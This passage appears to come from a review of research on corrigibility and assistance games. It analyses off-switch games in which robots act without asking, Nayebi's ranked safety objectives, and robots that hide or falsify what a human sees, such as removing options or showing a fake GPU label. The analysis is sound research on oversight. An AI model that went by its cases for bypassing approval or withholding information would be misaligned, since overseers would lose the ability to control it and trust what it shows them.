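Lazarski and Fisac recover corrigibility largely by strengthening the assumption about the human, who is one of the most idealized in this line of research. The off-switch theorem required her to approve good actions and veto bad ones. In Lazarski and Fisac's work, she also has to know the robot's prior and work out how a literal robot would respond to each of her moves, and the pragmatic robot has to count on her doing so.

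But the stronger assumption is only part of the explanation. How the robot interprets the human also matters, because the literal robot ignores even this ideal human.

Lazarski and Fisac also use a narrower notion of corrigibility than the usual one. They call the robot corrigible because the human can convey and achieve any goal, whatever the robot believed at the start, and Lazarski's thesis describes it as "corrigible by design". But the human can only choose among goals already on the robot's list. If she wants neither shape, or wants the robot to stop, she has no move for communicating that.

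### Whether a wrong model still leaves her in control

Lazarski and Fisac mention the worry that pragmatic robots are sensitive to whether the human is really teaching. They reply that these robots respond more to human cues "regardless of modeling accuracy", which gives people more control over the outcome and reduces the overconfidence of literal robots. Their evidence is proofs for the rational limit and calculated beliefs for the block game. They had no human participants and did not test the pragmatic robot with a literal human, the pairing Milli and Dragan warned about.

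The block game is simple enough to work out the missing case. The table shows how often the pair builds the right shape when b is 0.2 and this prior is accurate.

| Pair | She wants the wide shape | She wants the tall shape | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal robot, either human | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| Pragmatic robot, pedagogic human | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pragmatic robot, literal human | 100% | 50% | 60% |

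Lazarski and Fisac are right about control. With the pragmatic robot, any human who picks the right move can get either shape, whether or not the robot's model of her is accurate. But a literal human doesn't know that her choice matters, so when she wants the tall shape, she puts her block at the side half the time and ends up with the wrong one. She might learn the convention after a few failures, but nobody has tested this.

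The claim about overconfidence is harder to defend. When a literal human puts her block at the side, there is a one in three chance that she wants the wide shape. The literal robot assigns that same probability to the wide shape, while the pragmatic robot assigns it a probability of 1.

Which robot earns the higher average payoff depends on which part of the model is wrong. If the robot is wrong only about whether the human is teaching, Milli and Dragan's theorem applies and the pragmatic robot does worse, succeeding 60% of the time against the literal robot's 80%. But if the robot's prior is wrong and half of all users want the wide shape, the literal robot succeeds 50% of the time, while the pragmatic robot succeeds 75% of the time even if no users are teaching. This is the best case for Lazarski and Fisac's position, since people most need to be able to correct a robot when its starting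 beliefs are wrong.

With an accurate prior b below 1/3, the pragmatic robot does better on average when the chance that the human is teaching exceeds (1 − 3b)/(1 − b). This threshold is 50% when b is 0.2 and 78% when b is 0.1. In Milli and Dragan's data, 70% of the people asked to teach fitted the pedagogic model better, which falls between those two thresholds. That figure is only a rough guide because it comes from a different task, but it suggests that neither robot is the obvious choice even when people are trying to teach.

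#### Finding out which kind of human it is

A robot that could tell whether someone was teaching or simply acting wouldn't have to assume either. In *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues built a simulated observer to estimate how likely it was that a demonstrator meant to communicate, and its estimates were higher for the teaching group. A robot would still have to use that information well.

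*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tested a related skill in language models with another block-building game. Two speakers gave building instructions that sometimes left out a colour or a number. The builder could always fill one speaker's gaps by copying the previous structure. With the other speaker, only the literal words were reliable, and copying was wrong in 8 of the 12 incomplete instructions. The builder gained 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking a question. The best strategy was therefore to ask the literal speaker about every gap and never ask the other one.

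None of the three models came close to doing this.

| Model | Questions to the pragmatic speaker | Questions to the literal speaker | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

In a separate test without questions, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reported clearly less confidence when they filled gaps for the literal speaker, so they distinguished the two speakers but did not use the difference to decide when to ask. People did somewhat better. The 40 participants who asked any questions did so on 37.1% of trials with the literal speaker and 27.5% with the other speaker, even though they got no answers. Newer models have since replaced all three, and they may do better. But failing to act on what it has inferred about a person would matter for any robot that tries to choose between a literal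 and a pragmatic reading.

### Verdict

None of these games has an off switch, so they don't test whether the robot defers to one. A weaker property is the human's ability to steer the robot towards any goal on its list. A literal robot can take this ability away even from an ideal human, while a pragmatic robot preserves it in action-separable games if it assumes that the human is close to perfectly rational.

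The benefit to the human is **kept under a new condition**. In an action-separable game, a rational human who teaches a pragmatic robot does as well as she would with a robot that already knew her goal. If she acts literally, she can do worse with either a literal or a pragmatic robot, and when the prior is accurate she does no better with the pragmatic robot than with the literal one.

The robot's incentive to hide information is **not tested**, because the human and the robot see the same situation.

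## A human at the off switch who sees only part of the situation

In all the games so far, the human sees at least as much of the situation as the robot. In practice, people often have to approve things they haven't seen. A manager may sign off on a software change without reading the code, while the assistant that wrote it has read every line. Even with perfect judgement, she can make the wrong decision because she is missing a fact.

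Garber and colleagues modelled a human who sees only part of the situation in the partially observable off-switch game. They kept the human rational and gave the robot exactly her goals, changing only what each player knows. In some cases, the robot still acts without giving her the chance to switch it off.

### Two players with private observations

1. Chance picks a state of the world, which covers everything that affects the payoff, including the human's preferences and facts about the task.
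2. The human and the robot each receive a private observation of some part of that state.
3. They make the same moves as in the original off-switch game, each using only what they know.
4. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on the state and on whether the action happened.

Waiting carries no penalty, the game lasts one round, and both players know the rules and the probabilities. The solution is again the best pair of policies.

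In one of Garber and colleagues' examples, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The robot has code for the job, written for one of the two versions, and only the robot knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Her system | Legacy code (for 1.0) | Modern code (for 2.0) |
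|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

Suppose the robot always asks. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so she approves. The pair earns −1 in one version 2.0 case, +5 in the other, and nothing in the two version 1.0 cases, for an average of 1.

Now suppose the robot runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Her best answers stay the same, but she and the robot also gain the 3 points she would have turned down. The average rises to 7/4, and no other pair of policies does as well.

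When the robot has legacy code, running it is worth 1 on average. Asking is worth −0.5, because the human would refuse on version 1.0, where the code works, and approve on version 2.0, where it fails. The deference incentive Δ is therefore −1.5. With modern code, Δ is 2.5.

### Why the value-of-information argument fails

The off-switch theorem relied on the human stopping the action exactly when it is bad. A human who sees only part of the situation allows the action when it is good on average given what she has seen, so she can allow a bad action or stop a good one.

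Good's theorem about free information still holds. Suppose the robot could hear her answer and then decide for itself. With legacy code, it would infer from a refusal that she has version 1.0 and run the code, and it would infer from an approval that she has version 2.0 and not run it. With modern code, it would follow her answer. The pair would then earn an average of 2, the highest average possible.

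Learning her answers therefore raises the robot's expected payoff from 7/4 to 2, but always being bound by them lowers it from 7/4 to 1. Neth had already distinguished between learning from the human and deferring to her, but in his examples the two differed because her answers could be misleading. Here she answers honestly and makes the best decision she can.

### When the robot can always defer

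Garber and colleagues proved that if the robot's observation adds nothing to what the human already knows, there is still an optimal pair of policies in which the robot always waits for the human's decision, even if she can't see the whole situation herself. The original off-switch game is a case of this, since the human knew U and the robot had no private information.

Conversely, if her observation adds nothing to the robot's, there is an optimal pair in which the robot never waits. For that to be true, the robot must already know everything relevant that she knows, including her preferences. *The Veto Variable* (2026) calls deference "hostage to the information architecture", because a robot that can learn what she knows from another source may not need her answer.

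Communication can let the robot always defer to the human or remove its need to defer, depending on who shares information. If the robot can describe its whole observation to her before anyone acts, it can always defer. In the file example, it only has to say "legacy" or "modern", and the pair earns 2. If she instead tells the robot which version she has, the pair also earns 2, but the robot never needs to ask permission. Since the payoff is the same, a designer who cares only about payoff has no reason to prefer the arrangement that keeps the off switch in use.

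### How extra information can reduce deference

Between these extremes, better information or a larger set of possible messages never lowers the payoff of the best pair of policies. But neither consistently makes the AI defer more or less. Information counts as better here if adding noise to the new observations could produce the old ones, and neither player could learn from the noise what the other saw.

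In a variant of the file example, there are three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code.

| Her system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of the version number, she refuses when the version is 1.0 or 1.1 and approves when it is 2.0. The robot always asks, and the pair earns 1 on average.

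If she can see the full number, she refuses on 1.0 and approves on 1.1 and 2.0. These choices are right for code B, but for code A she turns down a gain of 1 on 1.0 and accepts a loss of 2 on 1.1. The robot therefore runs code A without asking, which brings the average to 4/3, compared with 7/6 if it always asked. Her better information would have helped even a robot that always asked, but it lets the robot do better still by bypassing her.

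Giving the robot less information can also make it defer to the human less often. *Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same paper, describes an assistant that fixes bugs for either a novice or an expert. Fixing bugs always helps the novice, but it helps the expert only if there are many bugs, since the assistant sometimes introduces new ones. An assistant that can distinguish few, some and many bugs asks permission unless there are many. If it can't distinguish some from many, it acts without asking in both cases, because on average that is better than letting the expert refuse. It therefore asks a third of the time instead of two-thirds.

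Limited communication can have the same effect. The earlier version also constructs a game in which the robot makes one of three observations. If it can't send messages, it always asks the human. With two possible messages, it uses them to identify the two rarer observations and acts alone on the third, which can be almost certain to occur. With three messages, it can identify every observation, and it always asks, as it did with none. The printed payoffs give a tie in the two-message case, because the robot would do equally well by always asking and using one message for two observations. The result still holds, because raising one of the twelve payoffs by half breaks the tie.

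These effects all occur because extra information or an extra message lets the pair take the action in a new combination of situations. The best new combination may require the robot to ask more or less often, depending on the payoffs.

### A human who ignores what a question implies

In the best solution to the first file example, the robot asks only about modern code, so the human can infer from the question which code it has. Real people may not draw such inferences, so Garber and colleagues also studied a human who decides as though the question carried no information. Giving her more information, or the robot less, can still reduce deference. Extra information can now also lower the pair's payoff. In one example, they earn 1/2 when she has a coarse view and 1/3 when she has a finer one. A robot that can alter what she sees would then have a reason to do so.

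*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives a warehouse example in which the consequences are worse. A robot about to grab an item from a high shelf detects a broken bracket that the operator on the floor can't see. To her, the grab is worth −840 if the bracket is broken and 430 if it is sound. She thinks there is a 30% chance that it is broken, so she values the grab at 49 on average and would approve it.

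Asking her lowers the payoff by 100. Since she would say yes anyway, the robot doesn't ask, and the stack most likely topples into the aisle. If she understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she would stop it. Asking would then be worthwhile even though the robot is only 50% sure she is the kind of operator who would want it to stop. When there is a hazard, asking would save 840 half the time and lose 100 every time, for an average net gain of 320.

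Tong concludes that designers should make the robot's questions credible warnings, for instance by making them rare. The failure also depends on the model restricting the robot to going ahead or asking. In the original off-switch game, the robot could also have cancelled the grab without asking.

Over repeated rounds, the operator can learn from accidents that these grabs are dangerous. The robot can also ask her even when it knows she will ignore the warning, so that she takes the hazard seriously next time. Tong shows that asking in such cases can be better than never asking, but does not work out the best long-run strategy.

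### Whether bypassing her is a problem

Garber and colleagues argue that one can still object when the robot runs the legacy code, even though the optimal pair of policies by definition earns the human the highest expected payoff available. The payoff in the model is only the function that best describes what she acts to maximize. It may not capture everything she cares about, because some preferences are hard to express in that form.

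In practice, the human also can't easily tell whether a robot that acts without asking has information she lacks or a faulty model, like Carey's robot with the sign error. In either case, the robot would be confident that acting was best for her.

It is less clear how often the problem arises, because Garber and colleagues leave open whether their examples resemble common situations. They also prove that finding the best pair of policies is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. Real people and robots will therefore often use other policies, and these results do not predict how often a robot would ask the human in those cases.

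### Shutting down without being told

A robot might make up for the human's limited view by working out for itself when it ought to stop. Carey and Everitt call a robot shutdown aligned if it shuts down whenever, given what she knows, letting it continue would be worse for her on average than shutting it down. She doesn't have to ask. They proved that a CIRL robot, the optimal robot in an assistance game, is shutdown aligned under four conditions:

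- The robot's observations tell it her values with certainty.
- The robot's own decision determines whether it shuts down.
- She never requests a shutdown when continuing would be better.
- The robot knows everything she observed when she decided whether to request a shutdown.

The last condition matters because the robot has to work out what a careful human in her position would request. Knowing her values isn't enough if, for example, she has seen a warning light and the robot doesn't know she has.

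The file example breaks the last two conditions. The robot doesn't know which version she has, and she refuses legacy code on version 1.0, where running it would be worth 3. The third condition is especially hard to meet for someone who sees only part of the situation, because she can avoid refusing good actions only if she can tell them from bad ones.

Even a shutdown-aligned robot may leave the human without control, as Carey and Everitt's manipulative chatbot does. If the user's preferences changed so that she simply wanted to be obeyed, the chatbot's behaviour would be worth −1 to her, while shutting it down would be worth 0.

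In another example, a CIRL robot gains slightly by distorting a person's requests and then decoding them. If it is wrong about how the distortion works, her payoff falls from about 2/3 to −2/3. A robot that follows her requests without distorting them gives her a payoff of 2/3 in both cases.

Carey and Everitt also identify conditions under which a shutdown-aligned robot has to obey a careful human's shutdown requests. One is that the robot remains uncertain whether she would want it to stop. This is hard to reconcile with the requirement that the robot know her values with certainty, and they acknowledge that the assumptions of the two results hold only in restricted circumstances.

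### Ranking obedience above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, takes a different approach. His robot doesn't defer because it is uncertain about what the human wants. It has five separate objectives, in order of priority:

1. Wait for the human's decision. Acting alone and switching itself off both count against it.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Say nothing false.
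4. Avoid actions that greatly change what could be achieved afterwards.
5. Do the task well.

The robot maximizes a weighted sum of its scores on these objectives. The weights are far enough apart that doing better on the task can't make up for a failure to wait. This requires the task payoff to have a known upper limit. Benavoli and colleagues also put obedience first, but used a special kind of utility instead of ordinary weights.

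Nayebi proved that in a one-round partially observable off-switch game, this robot always waits, keeps the switch working and doesn't lie. This holds whatever each player knows and however often the human errs, because the reward for waiting depends only on whether the robot waits. Giving the human more information therefore can't make the robot defer less.

In the file example, Nayebi's robot always asks. If it can tell the human which code it has, its fifth objective gives it a reason to do so, and they earn 2. If it can't, they earn 1, whereas they would earn 7/4 with a robot whose only goal was her payoff.

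#### What the guarantee gives up

A robot that always waits defers to the operator even when it knows more than she does. If it found the broken bracket, it would have to ask her to approve the grab instead of cancelling it, and would go ahead if she approved by mistake. Its truthfulness objective gives limited protection, because a robot that says nothing counts as fully truthful. It would warn her only if its lower-ranked objectives gave it a reason to.

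Nayebi shows that a corrigible robot can still leave the human worse off on average. To rule this out, he assumes, following Carey and Everitt, that the human asks for shutdown whenever it is needed and that shutting down does no harm on average. The human's expected payoff is then at least zero, which is a much weaker guarantee than the original theorem's.

The robot must also learn what counts as waiting, truth and low impact. Nayebi proved that, in a single round, the chance of a safety failure is at most proportional to the errors in the learned objectives and in the robot's planning. The approach replaces the problem of specifying everything a person wants with five narrower problems, but a serious error in the top objective could still disable the protection.

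His extension to many rounds applies only to robots that heavily discount future rewards. It requires each safety margin to exceed a bound on what the robot could gain in all future rounds. The smallest margin is less than the weight on the fourth objective, while the bound is more than eight times that weight multiplied by γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9, which means the robot values a reward in the next round at less than a ninth of the same reward now. This excludes a household robot that plans even a few steps ahead. The limit on the chance of failure also grows more than ninefold with each extra round.

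Nayebi also considers attackers who modify the robot. He proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary modified robot will ever violate corrigibility, although one can efficiently check its behaviour over a limited number of steps.

### Verdict

The robot stops deferring to the human when she sees only part of the situation, even if she is rational and the robot shares her goals. It defers again if it has no relevant private information or can tell her everything it has observed. Nayebi's robot defers in a single round without either condition, but only because its designers directly reward waiting.

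The original result about value also no longer holds. In the file example, always asking earns 1 and the best pair of policies earns 7/4, while a human who saw everything would earn 2.

The robot's incentive to hide information is **not tested** directly, because the robot in these off-switch games cannot change what the human observes.

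## When the robot gains by hiding information from the human

A robot that shares a person's goals often has good reason to give her more information. Suppose it installs software on a remote machine with logging switched off, and the installation works half the time. She then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 if the installation worked and loses 2 if it failed. Without a log, running the experiment would earn −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it and earns nothing. If the robot turns logging on first, she runs the experiment only when the installation worked and earns 0.5 on average. So the best robot turns logging on, even though this exposes a failure half the time.

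*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to contrast assistance games with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. RLHF trains a system to get favourable judgements, so the system may do better by hiding the error message. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the people judging see only part of what happened, then under some conditions RLHF is guaranteed to produce a system that makes its performance look better than it is.

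*Scalably Solving Assistance Games* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) accordingly lists incentives for deception among the drawbacks of RLHF that assistance games resolve. That is fair for the motive to look good, but a robot that shares the human's payoff exactly can have other reasons to keep information from her. Emmons and colleagues found three. In their games, as in the partially observable off-switch game, each player may see only part of the situation, but now the robot can also change what the human sees.

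### Interference by one action and by a whole policy

A robot's action interferes with the human's observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate payoff but given her more information. As in the off-switch games, one observation is more informative than another if adding noise to the first could produce the second. The equal-effects condition excludes cases where the robot leaves her less informed only because it is busy with something useful.

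Emmons and colleagues also define interference for a whole policy, which includes how the robot's actions depend on what it has seen. Suppose a faulty display shows a random negative number when it is cold outside and a random positive number when it is warm. A robot with better information about the weather replaces the number with its own temperature estimate. Each replacement, taken by itself, counts as interference because it destroys the original reading. But a person who knows that the robot does this can learn more from the new number than from the old one.

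Judging each action on its own would therefore condemn some robots that leave people better informed. Judging the whole policy avoids this, but it credits the robot with information that a person can get only if she knows the policy.

If she does know it, interference need not give her false beliefs. She can treat the robot as part of her environment and work out correct probabilities, though she will be less certain than she would be without the interference. This is why Emmons and colleagues call it interference rather than deception.

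### A human who plays optimally

A human wants to install CUDA, a package that lets programs use graphics chips. There are ten versions. She can see which are available, while only the robot can see which are compatible with her other software. The robot can remove any versions from the list before she reads it, but it can't send her a message. She earns 1 for installing a version that is both available and compatible, and 0 otherwise.

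If four versions are available and one is compatible, she has a one in four chance of choosing correctly from the full list. If the robot removes every incompatible version, she sees only the compatible one and earns 1.

Every optimal pair of policies in this game involves the robot removing something from the list. Leaving the list alone is the only action that doesn't interfere, but a robot that always does this tells the human nothing about compatibility. The human can be quite unsophisticated, because she only has to pick something from the list. However, if she takes the list at face value, she will make the right choice while wrongly believing that the missing versions are unavailable.

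The filtering is not interference when the robot's policy is considered as a whole, because the filtered list contains information about compatibility and so can't be produced by adding noise to the full list. Emmons and colleagues proved that every game of this kind has an optimal pair of policies without interference at the policy level. If a more informative policy has the same effects, the robot can switch to it, and the human can add the noise herself and act as she did before, so the pair's payoff stays the same. This result extends Good's theorem about free information to two players who share a payoff.

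They also proved that the robot never needs interfering actions if it has no private information, or if it can tell the human everything it has observed. In the CUDA example, the robot could leave the list intact and tell her which versions are compatible.

These results depend on the human making the best use of whatever information she receives. They fail for the next two humans because neither reliably does this.

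### A human who looks only at immediate outcomes

Suppose a human is choosing which of two machines in a computing cluster will run her job. Some machines are built around graphics chips (GPUs) and others around ordinary processors (CPUs) made by either Intel or AMD. She cares a lot about GPU versus CPU and a little about Intel versus AMD. The robot knows neither preference, but it will later choose between a GPU machine and a CPU machine for her. Running her first job on the better machine is worth 1, and running the later job on the right type is worth 10.

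Today both machines have CPUs, one from Intel and one from AMD. The human takes the one she likes better. That earns her 1 but reveals nothing about whether she prefers GPUs. If she is as likely to prefer GPUs as not, the robot guesses right half the time, which is worth 5 on average, for a total of 6.

The robot can instead make one of the two machines look like a GPU machine. The human then picks that one if she prefers GPUs and the other if she prefers CPUs, so the robot learns her preference from her choice. She gets her preferred processor only by luck, which is worth 0.5 on average, but the later job yields the full 10, for a total of 10.5.

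So the false label, like a survey question, helps the robot learn the human's preference. If the robot were already more than 95% confident of that preference, it would do better to show her the real machines and rely on its guess.

She might answer the question usefully even if she knew about the trick. If half of the machines labeled as having GPUs really have them, a person who prefers GPUs still does better by choosing the one with the GPU label. But the robot goes further here than in the CUDA example by showing her an option that doesn't exist. This counts as interference at both levels, because even someone who knew the robot's whole policy would learn less about the machines than she would have from the original display.

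The robot might not need to hide information if the human played optimally. She could choose the left machine to signal that she prefers GPUs and the right one to signal that she prefers CPUs, which also earns 10.5. Emmons and colleagues consider such a code implausible because the two players would have to agree on it beforehand, and she would have to ignore which of the two machines she wants.

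#### Why letting her speak removes the incentive

If she can tell the robot that she prefers GPUs, it doesn't need to interfere with the display. She gets her favourite processor today and the right machine later, for a total of 11. Interfering with the display was worthwhile only because her choice of machine was her one way to communicate, and communicating that way lost her half a point.

The channel has to run from the human to the robot, because she has the information the robot lacks. Letting only the robot send messages doesn't help. Emmons and colleagues proved that with channels in both directions, there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the robot doesn't interfere at either level, while the human takes her observations at face value and makes her choices for their immediate payoff.

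They acknowledge that asking makes sense for one decision but becomes cumbersome when the robot has many to make. In the example, if answering took time worth more than 0.5 to her, the false label would again be the better option. The channel from the robot is also limited, because the theorem assumes that she takes in what the robot tells her, which the operator in Tong's warehouse example does not do.

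### A noisy human who does worse with more information

Communication can't remove the third incentive, because it arises even when neither player has private information to share. For example, a human is deciding whether to run a command with flag 1 or flag 2. One flag is worth nothing, and the other is equally likely to be worth 7 or 1. The robot can show her either the full manual, which includes both flags' values, or a short summary, which identifies only the better flag.

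A rational human would choose correctly with either document and earn 4 on average. A Boltzmann-rational human makes more mistakes when the options seem close in value. With the summary, she expects the better flag to be worth 4, the average of 7 and 1, while the manual shows her which of those two values it has. The table gives her chance of choosing the better flag when β = 1.

| What she reads | Better flag is worth 7 | Better flag is worth 1 | Average payoff |
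|---|---|---|---|
| Full manual | 99.9% | 73.1% | 3.862 |
| Short summary | 98.2% | 98.2% | 3.928 |

The manual slightly improves her decision when the stakes are high but makes it much worse when they are low. Overall, she chooses the wrong flag about 13% of the time with the manual and 2% with the summary. Most of her mistakes with the manual do little harm, so the difference in payoff is small, but a robot acting in her best interest will still show her the summary.

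One might expect this incentive to fade as she becomes more rational. It does in the limit, but it first has to appear.

| β | Payoff with the manual | Payoff with the summary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.709 | 3.523 |
| 1 | 3.862 | 3.928 |
| 2 | 3.940 | 3.999 |
| 5 | 3.997 | 4.000 |

The summary is better only when β is above about 0.774. A very noisy human often gets even the important choice wrong, so it helps her to know that 7 points are at stake. A more reliable human gets that choice right anyway, and nearly all her mistakes happen when she has learned that the stakes are low.

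Emmons and colleagues proved that the pattern holds generally for single decisions. If β is small enough, extra information never lowers her payoff. If β is large enough, information lowers her payoff when it reveals only how much better the best option is, without changing which option is best. (The inequality printed in their second result points the wrong way, but the proof and the surrounding text make the meaning clear.) A sufficiently reliable human does benefit from information that can change her mind about which option is best. They also proved that for every β there is some game in which the robot must interfere at both levels to get the best result.

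In their mathematics, the human reads both the manual and the summary perfectly. After reading the manual, she gets careless because she has learned that the choice hardly matters. The summary helps by keeping her from finding that out. This differs from their explanation of the example, which is that a manual is long and easy to misread.

### How much the robot should hide

Sometimes the robot hides information that is useful to the human. To measure this trade-off, Emmons and colleagues simulated a game with five products. Each product has one quality that only the human can see and another that only the robot might see. Both are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the product is worth their sum. The robot hides some products, and the human picks from the rest using only the quality she can see.

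They varied β from 0.01 to 100, the number of products the robot could assess from none to five, and the number it hid from none to four. For each setting, they measured the average payoff over 30,000 simulated rounds. The robot always hid the products it expected to be worst, and it treated any it couldn't assess as average.

For a human who always picks the best-looking product, the average payoffs also follow exactly from the rules:

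| Products hidden | Robot can assess none | Robot can assess two | Robot can assess all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.333 | 1.333 | 1.333 |
| 1 | 1.300 | 1.352 | 1.383 |
| 2 | 1.250 | 1.333 | 1.417 |
| 3 | 1.167 | 1.292 | 1.417 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 1.208 | 1.333 |

If the robot has no private information, hiding products from the human can only do harm. As the robot learns more, it should hide more, but even a robot that can assess everything should leave her two or three products to choose from. If it leaves only one, it makes the decision for her without using her own information.

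The best number of products to hide also depends on the human's rationality, β. When β is close to zero, she picks almost at random, and a robot that can assess two products does best by hiding all but one. This raises her average payoff from about 1.00 to 1.21. As β grows, the robot does best by hiding fewer products, because her own judgement becomes worth using.

Hiding products is also a crude substitute for telling the human about them. If the robot could tell a rational human the hidden quality of all five, she would earn about 1.48 on average, more than with any amount of hiding. The simulated robot cannot do this, and Emmons and colleagues leave open whether the same trends appear in other games.

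### Whether this is a safety failure or real help

By definition, an optimal robot hides information only when doing so makes the human better off. Much of this would resemble filtering search results or condensing a document to one page, which people usually appreciate and few would call deception.

Economists have made a stronger case for withholding information from people with limited attention. *Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) studies a well-meaning adviser and a person who ignores some information because processing it takes effort. If there is only one issue to learn about, the adviser should always reveal everything. If there are several, leaving some information out can lead the person to pay more attention to the rest and make better decisions. *Optimal Attention Management* (2020), by the same economists, gives the example of a teacher preparing a student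 for an exam whose answers are "true", "false" or "uncertain". When paying attention takes a moderate amount of effort, the teacher can raise the student's score by presenting some of the clear-cut answers as uncertain.

This fits the story about the long manual better than Boltzmann noise does, but it depends on the teacher caring only about the exam score while the student also cares about the effort. A robot in an assistance game is supposed to share the human's whole payoff, including her effort. If she chooses for herself what to ignore, having more information available can't make her worse off. The argument therefore justifies a paternalistic robot, which puts the quality of her decisions above her own view of what they are worth to her.

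A robot might also withhold information because someone else would receive it too. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) models an AI whose advice reaches both a defender and an attacker with opposite interests. In some of these games, the AI can help the defender by revealing part of what it knows, but not by revealing all of it.

One reason to call interference a safety failure is that real robots are not optimal. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that interference might harm the human if the robot's goals are slightly wrong or it acts suboptimally, and they expect real assistants to interfere for a mix of good and bad reasons. As with a robot that acts without asking, the human may be unable to tell the good reasons from the bad. If a version is missing from the list, she sees the same list whether the robot removed it because it was incompatible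 or because of a bug.

Even a small error in the robot's model of her can make hiding information harmful. In the flag example, a robot that correctly believes β = 1 gains her 0.066 by showing the summary. If her β is really 0.5, the summary loses her 0.185. If those are the only two possibilities, the robot should show the summary only when it is at least 74% sure that β is 1. A robot that is overconfident in its model of her will hide too much, possibly including the evidence she would need to notice the mistake.

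Interference could also make the off switch worthless, because a robot could always wait for the human's decision and still determine the outcome by choosing what she sees before she decides. *The Alignment Problem Under Partial Observability*, a Berkeley dissertation, covers both interference and the off switch but treats them as separate questions.

The second reading is the better guide for designers, because a robot can get most of the benefits of hiding information in other ways. In every example here where the robot hides information to pass on what it knows or to find out what the human wants, a message works at least as well. Only the noisy human benefits from not knowing, and in the flag example she gains less than 2%. A robot could offer her the summary first and keep the manual available, so that she could at least check what it had left out.

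### Verdict

The robot's openness is **lost**, because a robot that shares the human's goals exactly can still have reason to hide information from her. In the cluster example, it shows her something false. If she plays optimally, the robot can avoid interfering with her observations when it has no private information or can tell her everything it has observed. If she decides by immediate outcomes, she also needs a way to tell the robot what she wants. Neither of these conditions is enough if she is Boltzmann-rational.

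Deference is **not tested**, because none of these games has an off switch.

The benefit to the human is **kept under a new condition**, that the robot has the right model of her. She then does at least as well with the interference as without it, though she can still do worse than an ideal human with full information would.

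## A human who is still learning, or cannot rank, what she wants

In all the games so far, the human knew what she wanted, even if she made a mistake with the off switch or lacked some information. But people often ask for help before they know what they want. Someone who has just moved to a new town can't tell an assistant which café she likes best, because she hasn't tried them all. Others know their options well but can't rank them, and some make a plan but abandon it when they pass a doughnut shop.

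### Finding out what she likes by trying it

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, gave the newcomer a robot. A multi-armed bandit is a standard model of learning by trial and error, named after slot machines. Each option, or arm, pays out at random, and the player doesn't know the averages at the start. In the assistive version, every round has three steps:

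1. The human asks for an arm, based on the payouts she has seen.
2. The robot hears her request and pulls either that arm or another one.
3. She sees which arm the robot pulled and what it paid. The robot never sees the payout.

She can learn only from the arms the robot pulls, and her requests are all the robot has to learn from. The aim is to keep regret low, where regret is the total payoff lost by not always pulling the best arm.

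If the human already knew the best arm and only occasionally made mistakes, the robot could pull the arm she had asked for most often, and the expected regret would stay below a fixed limit however long they played. There is no such limit when she is still learning, because the pair can do no better than a lone player who sees every reward, and that player's regret grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds.

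#### Two cafés

Suppose a visit to a café is either good (worth 1) or bad (worth 0). The human and the robot both know that visits to the old café are good half the time. Visits to the new one are good 80% of the time, but neither of them knows this. She might learn in one of two ways:

- If she is greedy, she starts at the new café and keeps asking for it as long as at least half of her visits there have been good.
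- If she follows a rule called win-stay-lose-shift, she asks for the same café after a good visit and the other one after a bad visit.

Acting alone, the greedy human has a 25% chance of eventually giving up on the new café for good, so her long-run average is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.725. The win-stay-lose-shift human never settles on one café. She makes five-sevenths of her visits to the new one, so she averages slightly less, about 0.714.

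The win-stay-lose-shift human is much easier for a robot to help than the greedy human. She asks for the same café again if her last visit was good and a different one if it was bad, so the robot can learn as quickly as if it saw the payouts itself. The greedy human's requests contain much less information. If her first ten visits to the new café were good, she would need eleven bad ones in a row before she asked for anything else.

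Chan and colleagues proved the general result for arms whose reward is either 0 or 1. A human who plays alone using win-stay-lose-shift loses a fixed fraction of the possible reward however long she plays, but with the right robot she does as well as the best possible learner playing alone.

This help reduces her control. Once the robot knows that the new café is better, it takes her there nearly every time. She still asks for the old one after each bad visit, so the robot refuses about 20% of her requests. It treats each request as a report on her last visit, and a robot that interpreted "stop" in the same way would keep going.

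#### When the robot can help

Chan and colleagues found that a robot can bring the average regret per round down to zero if the human asks most often for the arm with the best average so far, which is a fairly weak condition. The robot keeps trying every arm, but less and less often, and otherwise pulls the arm she has requested most. The forced trials matter because they let her see more results from arms she abandoned too early.

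A robot that assumes she already knows what she wants leaves them out. In the café example, suppose the robot follows her most frequent request and breaks ties by choosing her latest one. There is a 20% chance that the first visit to the new café goes badly. If it does, the greedy human asks for the old café, the robot agrees, and they never return to the new one.

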